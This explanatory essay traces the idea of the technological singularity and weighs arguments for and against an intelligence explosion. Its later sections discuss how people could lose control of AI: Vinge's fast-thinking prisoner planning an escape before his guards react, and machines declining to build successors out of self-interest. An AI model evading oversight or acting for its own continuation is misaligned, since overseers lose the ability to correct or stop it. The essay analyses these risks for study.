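# The technological singularity: the point at which people could no longer keep up with artificial general intelligence

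## What people mean by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which artificial intelligence (AI) drives change faster than people can understand, predict or control. Those who expect it think that machines will become better than people at intellectual work, including designing better machines, and that people will then stop being the main source of new technology. Some of them look forward to this and some dread it. Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the event has no agreed threshold or set date. Writers have also used the word for several ideas, not all of them compatible.

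Recent usage puts the stress on pace. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, addressed economists and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, and published the speech as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). By his definition, the singularity is a future in which AI systems speed up scientific and technical progress so much that people find it hard to keep up. (Clark thinks it began in 2026, as do several other technology executives.)

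"Hard to keep up" is a loose test, though, because people have struggled for generations to keep up with ordinary new technologies such as the telephone. A useful definition needs some account of what people would no longer be able to do, and why this change would differ from earlier ones. Writers have given several such accounts since the 1950s.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

People were uneasy about accelerating technology before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of forecasts of such acceleration, gives the example of the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalized from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling to a "Law of Acceleration".

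The history of the term "singularity" begins with a tribute to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found the theory of computing and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the tribute, *John von Neumann*, the following year. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's paraphrase of an undated conversation, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

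Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added intelligent machines to the idea. He recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. In that piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that nobody can see past. He compared it to the knotted space-time inside a black hole. He also complained, as a novelist, that a believable story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

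Vinge gave a fuller statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network could do so together with its users, people could become so closely joined to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain itself. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the best analogy was with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran those experiments even faster would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and at that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded".

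Vinge also distinguished this idea from what Ulam had reported, because von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking only of more ordinary progress. For Vinge the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence, without which the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Clark's emphasis on pace has a second precursor in a 1989 story for the magazine *Analog*. Its writer, Marc Stiegler, credited Vinge with the idea but described it as a time when "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". Strictly, that could happen without any machine being cleverer than a person.

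Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the word to a mass readership with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, he defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and has such deep effects that it irreversibly transforms human life. He based this on long-run trends that he read as exponential. Vinge had listed the merging of people and computers as one possible route to superhuman intelligence, but Kurzweil saw it as the end result. He expected human thought to move step by step onto non-biological hardware until no distinction remained between person and machine. By the end of the century, he predicted, the non-biological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

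In Kurzweil's picture, people who merge with machines do keep up. He wrote that the change would look like a rupture in history from "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity", which leaves open how it would look to everyone else. Many readers took the merger to be the whole of the singularity. Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) introduces the singularity simply as the idea that man and machine will merge, and Kurzweil's sequel, then newly published, is subtitled *When We Merge With AI*. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, have both described an eventual merger as the only hope of controlling machines much cleverer than people.

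### Three schools and an asymptote

By 2007 the term had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, complained that they were being mashed together into "Singularity paste". In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he sorted them into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology, and that people therefore underestimate future change when they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

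Yudkowsky called Vinge's school "event horizon", after the boundary around a black hole. Light cannot escape from inside that boundary, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. The school's core claim is that every advance so far has come from human brains, and that a future shaped by better brains will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, because you would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it would do.

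The third school expects an intelligence explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating progress caused by AI systems building better AI systems. The phrase comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Yudkowsky counted himself in this school. The school's strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that intelligence keeps rising rapidly until it nears physical limits.

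The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer hardware to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the event horizon, the claim that no one can predict what a superior mind will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, since progress would no longer follow the old curve once fast electronic minds were doing the research. Kurzweil's figure for the end of the century is a prediction of this kind. It would be consistent to use the curves to date the arrival of smarter-than-human machines and predict nothing after that, but few forecasters have done so.

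The other two schools, intelligence explosion and event horizon, also conflict, although Yudkowsky did not work through this conflict. The claim that an intelligence explosion will quickly reach the limits of physics is a substantial prediction about a future that the event horizon school considers unpredictable.

Vinge was less strict than the school of thought that Yudkowsky attributed to him. In a remark reproduced by Elon University, he said he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet he spent the last part of his 1993 paper guessing at what lay beyond it. He suggested, for example, that later minds would copy and merge pieces of themselves. The defensible version of his view is the weaker claim that ordinary forecasting stops working, rather than the claim that nothing can be foreseen.

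A fourth meaning comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, took this meaning nearly literally in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where he described the singularity as a scenario in which self-accelerating advances cause infinite progress in finite time. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the technological singularity is not a mathematical singularity, and gave the function 1/(1 − *t*), where *t* is time, as an example of one. The function equals 1 at the start, 2 when *t* is 0.5, 10 when *t* is 0.9 and 100 when *t* is 0.99. It has no value at *t* = 1, where the graph has an asymptote, a vertical line that it approaches but never touches. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

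Exponential growth does not produce a singularity in the mathematical sense, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals is still finite on every date. Walsh pointed out that many proponents of the singularity argue only for exponential growth. Kurzweil went somewhat further and wrote of "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Such growth is superexponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential curve. But it has no vertical asymptote either, and Kurzweil said explicitly that growth rates would stay finite.

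Amnon Eden, in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), thinks the word "singularity" was borrowed from black holes rather than from mathematics. That is plainly right for Vinge's 1983 article but less convincing for Ulam's sentence, since "essential singularity" is a standard term in complex analysis, a branch of mathematics. It means a point near which a function neither settles towards a limit nor simply runs off to infinity. If the two mathematicians had that sense in mind, their metaphor concerned wild behaviour more than endless growth, but Ulam did not say whether they did.

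Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, gave a longer list in *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), which included the mere emergence of superintelligence and a "phase transition" to new forms of organisation. Eden instead treated the singularity as a combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That is close to how most people now use the word, and it explains why they so often mistake evidence for one of the three for evidence of them all. For example, a chart of faster chips is relevant to acceleration but does not show that anyone has lost the ability to foresee what comes next.

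### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the best people in almost every intellectual field. Much of the argument over the singularity is about how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. Vinge thought the leap was small.

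He also distinguished two ways a machine could be more capable than a person. It might think as a person does but much faster, which he called weak superhumanity, or it might think in ways that no person could manage at any speed, which he called strong superhumanity. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach a single human insight. Hutter drew a related distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. He noted that if everything sped up uniformly, the people inside would notice nothing, so people could fall behind in a speed explosion only if they stayed at the old speed while something else sped up.

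Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the feedback loop in which AI helps to design its successor, which then helps to design the next. Sanders defines it as a process in which an AI improves its own intelligence without human input, while others use the term for research in which people still choose the goals and check the results. Altman's phrase "full RSI", from a December 2026 podcast, suggests a scale with the automatic version at the far end. He said he was not highly confident that nothing would go wrong for people if developers started full RSI. RSI need not lead to an intelligence explosion, because AI could help to build better AI for years while each round yielded less than the one before.

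Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is hard if it happens too fast for people to correct its course and soft if it is slow enough that they can. Vinge cited a story in which the major changes take hours, and other writers have imagined them taking decades. "Hard" and "soft" describe speed relative to how quickly people can react, so a five-year takeoff might be soft for a government that had prepared and hard for one that had not. A hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, because human researchers might make one very large advance by themselves.

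### Four ways of failing to keep up

Clark's phrase covers at least four abilities: understanding what AI produces, predicting what it will do, correcting or stopping it, and competing with it at work. People could lose any one of these without losing the others, and each loss would need a different remedy.

Mathematics is a clear example of people having trouble understanding what AI produces. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers written by an unreleased AI model on more than 370 unsolved problems, including some of the most famous in the field. Kahn reports that some mathematicians expect to need months, and perhaps years, to work through the proofs. The backlog may turn out to be temporary, since people can still understand a proof that takes them two years to work through. It would be more serious if they could not understand a result however long they studied it, or if new results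 always arrived faster than they could read them.

Yudkowsky illustrated failed prediction with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict exactly where Deep Blue will move, you have to play chess at its level. But a spectator who could not guess any of its moves could still have safely bet on it to beat an ordinary club player. People may therefore be able to foresee the result without foreseeing the steps, but this helps only when they know the machine's goal, as they do in chess. With future AI models, even the range of results is uncertain. According to Sanders, Altman finds it hard to have a strong intuition about what such models will be able to do, or how quickly.

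The simplest difficulty in correcting or stopping a machine is time. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does. If a guard needs one minute to react, the prisoner has nearly two years to plan. The guards may have a good lock and an accurate idea of what the prisoner wants, and still act too late. The example is hypothetical and doesn't assume that any existing system is like the prisoner, but it shows how people could lose control of a machine they still understand and can predict. People's ability to check what an AI system does and to correct or stop it is usually called oversight. Checking a system depends on understanding it, so oversight and understanding are linked, though distinct. Altman said that things we cannot understand "may also be harder for us to control".

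Of the abilities people could lose, the ability to compete is the one whose loss is already easiest to see. Clark told his audience in Bangkok that AI already writes software better and more efficiently than nearly all professional programmers. Anthropic sells such systems, so he is not a neutral witness, but the example is clear. An engineer may lose her job to a program while her former manager can still read and test its work and switch it off. In that case, the engineer has failed to keep up but the manager has not. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs as the singularity approached, but he counted this as a symptom of the singularity, which for him was the runaway growth in intelligence itself.

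## The argument that smarter machines would build still smarter ones

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the argument for runaway growth in intelligence in a single paragraph. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and people would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

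Much of Good's paper is about how people might build the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, in a passage that Vinge later quoted. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no grounds for that figure, but his argument needs something like it. If a machine slightly more intelligent than a person cost a million times as much as one that only matched a person, there would be no intelligence explosion.

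Designing machines is clearly intellectual work, though building them also takes factories, electricity and experiments, which the argument leaves out. A machine that designs better than people do can improve on what people would have built, but it is less clear why it could improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied this missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that because people built the first such machine, it lies within the range of what people can design. A better designer can go beyond that range, so it can design a machine better than itself.

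The argument works only if "people" means the same thing throughout. Good's machine surpasses any single person, but large teams with computers build advanced machines. A machine may therefore be better at designing machines than each engineer in a laboratory, but no better than all of them working together. Its owners could perhaps make up the difference by running thousands of copies of it.

An intelligence explosion also depends on a larger assumption, that each step makes the next at least as easy, so that growing ability keeps pace with growing difficulty. Good did not state this assumption. Without it, intelligence could level off even if every machine can design a better one. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the successor manages a gain of 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. The series never ends, but no machine in it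 is ever more than 22 per cent more intelligent than the first. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the assumption as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence, and called it an open problem.

### Sooner as well as smarter

Good's argument also includes no dates, so a series of ever better machines could take ten thousand years. Vinge added in 1993 that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". In other words, the generation time, which is how long each generation takes to create the next, will shrink.

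Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with working out the simplest version of the argument, in 1985. It assumes that computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are human-level AI systems running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. All the doublings together fit into four years. If each new machine were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would grow beyond any limit within those four years, if the laws of physics allowed it.

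Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, so Vinge's claim needs separate support. The usual argument for it is incomplete, because faster thinking shortens only the part of each cycle spent thinking. It doesn't shorten the time needed to build a chip factory. If each new AI model needs a longer training run than the last, the time between generations could even grow while the designers speed up.

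### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part was false. He used three labels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

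1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers qualifies every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He wanted a conclusion that was cautious about dates but still worth debating.

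Chalmers gave two main reasons for expecting human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behaviour, which let him set aside some philosophers' objection that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside it. In 2010 he said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have little reason to say so now that an AI model has written hundreds of papers on unsolved problems in mathematics.

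The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the process to produce a genius. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. This helps the argument, since developers have built their most capable systems with machine learning.

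The third premise contains Good's reasoning, and Chalmers made explicit the assumption behind it, which he called the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, it can then design a system at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so can each of its successors. At that rate, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original creator. The argument only needs the thesis to hold for one kind of system, over as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

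A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He kept the definition narrow because the argument would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war, a disaster caused by the machines themselves, or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives. People might lose the wish to build such systems, or governments might ban them. The machines might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they saw that successors would not be in their interest. Good had already come across this last possibility in a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself, part by part,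 until it was unrecognizable.

Chalmers thought motives were the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, but he was not confident that they would. He asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might try to stop the research, and the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then get there first.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and weak returns

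Chalmers offered little direct evidence for proportionality. He observed that Alan Turing's design ability was only a relatively small amount above the average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer, so the case shows little about how intelligence affects design ability. Thorstad is right about this, and without the example the thesis is supported only by its general plausibility.

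Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the returns to fall. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are harder to catch. Semiconductor firms, for example, kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, only by using ever more labour and capital, while research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problems themselves and not from who does the research, so putting machines in charge would not remove it.

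The natural reply is that machines could greatly increase the amount of research done. Chalmers mentions Solomonoff's idea of a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. By Thorstad's own count, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022. People supplied the extra research effort over that period, and a researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train. If the chips had been doing the research, an eighteenfold increase in effort would have been easy to supply.

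That reply assumes that more computing power produces much more useful thought, which Thorstad doubts. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. Few people would say that computers are 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. If intelligence grows this slowly relative to computing power, an intelligence explosion would require even faster growth in computing power.

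This is his best argument, but it depends on how performance is measured. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The measures used in the other fields don't work this way, so the evidence for weak returns there stands. Chalmers recognised that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his own argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. He asked only for a measure that fits our intuitions, but intuitions don't help much in deciding whether a machine has become 10 per cent or 5 per cent more intelligent.

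Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is easier to make precise. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. A ten-month design cycle that includes a fixed one-month wait for a factory will always take at least a month. Thorstad also cites physical limits, since the transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. He writes at one point that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, but his example shows only that it would limit the speed-up. A tenfold limit would rule out Solomonoff's infinite series, but a tenfold speed-up would still be a very large change for anyone trying to keep up. On physical limits, Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution stopped near the upper limit of possible intelligence. That shows that intelligence greater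 than ours is possible, but not that anyone will find a quick way to reach it.

The objections are strongest against the largest claims. Thorstad grants that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten a process that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He disputes growth through many orders of magnitude. A reader can accept nearly everything he says and still worry that people will be unable to keep up with machines a few times as capable as themselves.

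### Must designers understand what they build?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked an earlier part of the argument in 2011, in response to Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding it in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, which Allen and Greaves thought was more likely to slow down. They wrote that understanding the structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted by The Dish in *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011), and called this the complexity brake. They thought that duplicating a brain would not avoid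 this problem, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also discusses.

*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) answered that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, and AI developed differently, but his general point has held up well. Developers built today's AI models by training large artificial neural networks on data, with no theory of the brain and little theory of the networks. Good had partly foreseen this. He believed that designers would need to know more about the brain or about thought, but he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" that learned from reward and correction, as a child does, so its builders might not need a detailed theory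 of meaning.

So the complexity brake did not stop people from getting a long way towards human-level AI, but it could still apply later. If trial and error stops yielding improvements, the next designer will need to understand how its own kind of mind works, and that may become harder with every generation. This version of the brake is, however, a special case of Thorstad's claim about ideas, and the same reply applies, because the designer trying to understand the more complex mind would also be more capable.

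### Companies that already improve their own tools

The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam offered an apparent counterexample. He observed that Intel's thousands of engineers and many computers are together far more capable than any one person, and that they use Intel's chips to design better chips. By Good's reasoning, this should have led to an intelligence explosion long ago, but it has produced steady exponential growth instead.

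*The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (Hertling, 2014), a friendly rebuttal of Naam, compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows. The comparison is fair as a comment on dates, but it doesn't explain the Intel case. A better answer is that Intel's loop is incomplete, because new chips speed up the computers but not the engineers. The human share of the work therefore limits the pace, like the month spent waiting for a factory. In Good's argument, the designer itself is improved. On this reading, Intel shows what to expect while people still do an essential part of the work, but is little guide to what would happen after they stopped.

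Naam also argued that the difficulty of building a mind probably rises faster than the mind's intelligence, so that doubling the intelligence more than doubles the work. This argument would apply to a closed loop. In a calculation that Gwern quotes, Naam found that if the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, too little for the improvement to sustain itself.

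The figure of 70 per cent is wrong. If the team has an intelligence of 1, it has built an AI of intelligence 2, which on Naam's assumption is a task of difficulty 4. An AI twice as able as the team should manage a task of difficulty 8 in the same time. The square root of 8 is about 2.8, so the new AI is some 40 per cent more intelligent than its designer. The next gain is about 19 per cent and the one after that 9 per cent, and the series levels off at four times the intelligence of the team. Naam's assumption therefore counts against the proportionality thesis, but it leads to improvement that fades over several generations rather than failing at the first. The calculation also gives every generation the same amount of time and a single copy of the designer, and relaxing either condition would raise the limit.

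### One intelligence or many abilities

All these calculations treat intelligence as a number, and many people doubt that it is one. After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, by comparison with people and mice, but it assumes a common scale for the comparison. A person who is good at chess may be bad at calming a crying child, and there may be no fact about which of two quite different minds is more intelligent.

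Chalmers anticipated this objection and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs two capacities. The first must be self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with still more; his example is programming skill. The second is an ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that must rise when the first rises far enough. If both conditions hold, the first capacity grows explosively and the second rises too.

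The restatement answers the objection and usefully weakens the argument. A rapid increase in programming ability would not guarantee a similar increase in diplomacy, wisdom or happiness. Chalmers calls the absence of such a link a correlation obstacle and accepts that the strength of the link is an open question. He adds that the link can be indirect, since a brilliant programmer with no talent for diplomacy may still be able to write a program that is good at it. But someone would then have to judge whether the program is good at diplomacy.

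### Learning that needs contact with the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems may soon automate AI research. But he denies that a data centre full of automated researchers would quickly become superintelligent at everything else, because most skills take practice and the researchers would have nothing to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

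AI models are good at writing software, he argues, because the internet holds enormous amounts of actual software. For most other work, it holds only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. No archive records, move by move, how people close a funding round or negotiate with an armed group.

One reply to Reed is that future models will learn from far fewer examples. He answers that this doesn't help where there are no examples. Another is that the machines could simulate the missing experience. But that would require already having a way to recognize success, and the available substitutes are poor. Reed notes that on one test of software repair, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some of the information doesn't exist until customers, voters or opponents respond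 to something new. Reed compares this to his own elaborate plans for a twelve-hour board game, which become useless about five minutes after real opponents sit down.

The remaining reply, and the hardest for Reed to answer, is that the machines would not need to know everything in advance if they could learn quickly on the job, as people do. He answers that nobody could tell which learning method is best without trying the methods on a varied set of real problems. Human learning only partly supports this view. Evolution shaped our ability to learn on problems of food, weather and other people, yet that ability also works for quantum mechanics and corporate finance. A learner evidently needs varied problems, but they may not have to be the ones it will later face. Machines could also gather experience faster than people, since thousands of copies can do so at once and pool what they learn,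 though this would not speed up a clinical trial or an election.

In Chalmers's terms, Reed has found a correlation obstacle. He largely doesn't dispute the central loop, because developers can run and score much of AI research on a computer, but he doubts that all other abilities will improve along with it. He still thinks superintelligence is possible, and he doesn't expect the world to look normal in fifty years. If he is right, superintelligence will arrive one line of work at a time, as companies put their systems to use and learn from the results.

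### Which premises observation can settle

Two parts of the argument need no evidence. Enough proportionate steps would add up to superintelligence as a matter of arithmetic, and designing machines is intellectual work almost by definition. The rest is empirical, including the proportionality thesis, which has had surprisingly little attention given how much depends on it. When Chalmers replied in 2012 to 26 commentaries on his paper, he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the thesis.

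Researchers could test this argument by giving successive generations of AI the same research problem and the same computing budget, then seeing whether the improvement each one finds grows, holds steady or shrinks. Without a fixed budget, a company that spends more every year will seem to have machines that improve themselves. The test needs to cover several generations, or it will repeat the mistake of the Turing example. It also needs a unit of improvement that doesn't assume the conclusion, such as the number of months a human team would have needed to find the same improvement, which avoids measuring intelligence itself.

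To match human designers, AI would have to match whole research organisations, so beating individual engineers on short tasks is not enough. The test of whether the methods are extendible will come above the human level, where developers run out of human work for a machine to imitate.

Testing Vinge's claim about pace requires recording the time between generations of machines, and how much of it is spent on thinking and how much on factories, training runs and experiments. Vinge wrote in 1993 that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the complex design work behind it. Performance did not level off on that schedule, and transistor counts were still rising in 2022. By then, though, many forecasters thought that Moore's law was ending or had already ended, so the levelling off that Vinge described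 may only have been delayed.

Defeaters are the exception, since no experiment can show in advance what governments, companies or machines will choose to do. Reed's claim is easier to check. He is wrong if models that improve at AI research also improve at selling, negotiating and running clinical trials without new records from those fields to learn from. If those gains come only after companies have used the models in those fields, abilities outside the laboratory will grow no faster than that use provides experience to learn from.

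## The argument that people could no longer understand or control the machines

Even if Good was right that machines would design better machines until one was superintelligent, people would not necessarily lose control of it. His conclusion depended on the machine being docile enough to explain how to control it, and his argument doesn't show whether it would be. People could fall far behind a superintelligence and still be in charge if it answered their questions and stopped when asked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also treats loss of control as a further risk, which full recursive self-improvement "might" increase.

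People can also lose control of machines that are not superintelligent. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, automated trading programs that were not intelligent in any meaningful sense reacted to one another too quickly for anyone to follow, while American share indices fell by 5 or 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast.

An argument for loss of control therefore needs its own premises. The usual ones are that advanced machines will do things people cannot understand, that people cannot reliably correct or stop what they cannot understand, and that the machines will sometimes need correcting. Developers might make correction unnecessary by aligning AI, which means giving it goals that match what people want, but *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that even with perfect alignment, "something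 vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People would then depend on the machine's goodwill, as a small child depends on a parent's, which would be a loss of control but not necessarily a disaster.

People might fail to follow a machine because it works too fast, reasons too deeply for them, or produces too much to read. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

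### Speed

The argument from speed is older than Good's. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science* in 1960. He was thinking of Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat Samuel. Wiener granted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build. But if working out what a machine is doing takes longer than the machine takes to do it, he thought their criticism might come too late to matter. In the same way, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react.

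Wiener argued that before people start a machine nobody can interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. People often get this wrong, which he illustrated with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. Even if he was right, a machine without a will can still move too fast for people to control, as the car does in Wiener's example.

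Vinge's imaginary prisoner thinks a million times as fast as his guards, so he would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds. No existing machine is that fast. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) puts the output of a leading model on fast hardware at about 1,000 tokens per second, a token being a word or part of one. People read about four words a second, so the model writes nearly 200 times as fast as a person reads. In half a day it could produce more than a reviewer gets through in a working year. This comparison overstates the model's speed of thought, since it may need many more words than a person to reach the same conclusion, but a reviewer still could not keep up with its output.

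The simple remedy for a machine's speed is to make it wait. In the 2010 crash, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The pause worked because the programs could not trade that contract without the exchange. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner would also have to wait if a guard had to open every door. The danger is that a machine could do too much between approvals, or that its owners could find approvals too slow and stop requiring them.

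### Depth

Vinge's unpredictability argument would apply even to a machine that thought at human speed. If you could always predict a chess program's next move, you could play that move yourself and win as often as the program does against any opponent. So if you play worse than the program, you cannot always predict it. The same reasoning applies to designing drugs, and to anything else where knowing what an expert would do lets you do it yourself.

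This argument is close to a proof, but it only rules out predicting exact choices in advance and without help. An average chess player can follow a grandmaster's explanation of a move she would never have found. As the Deep Blue example showed, she can also predict that the better player will win, even if she can't predict how.

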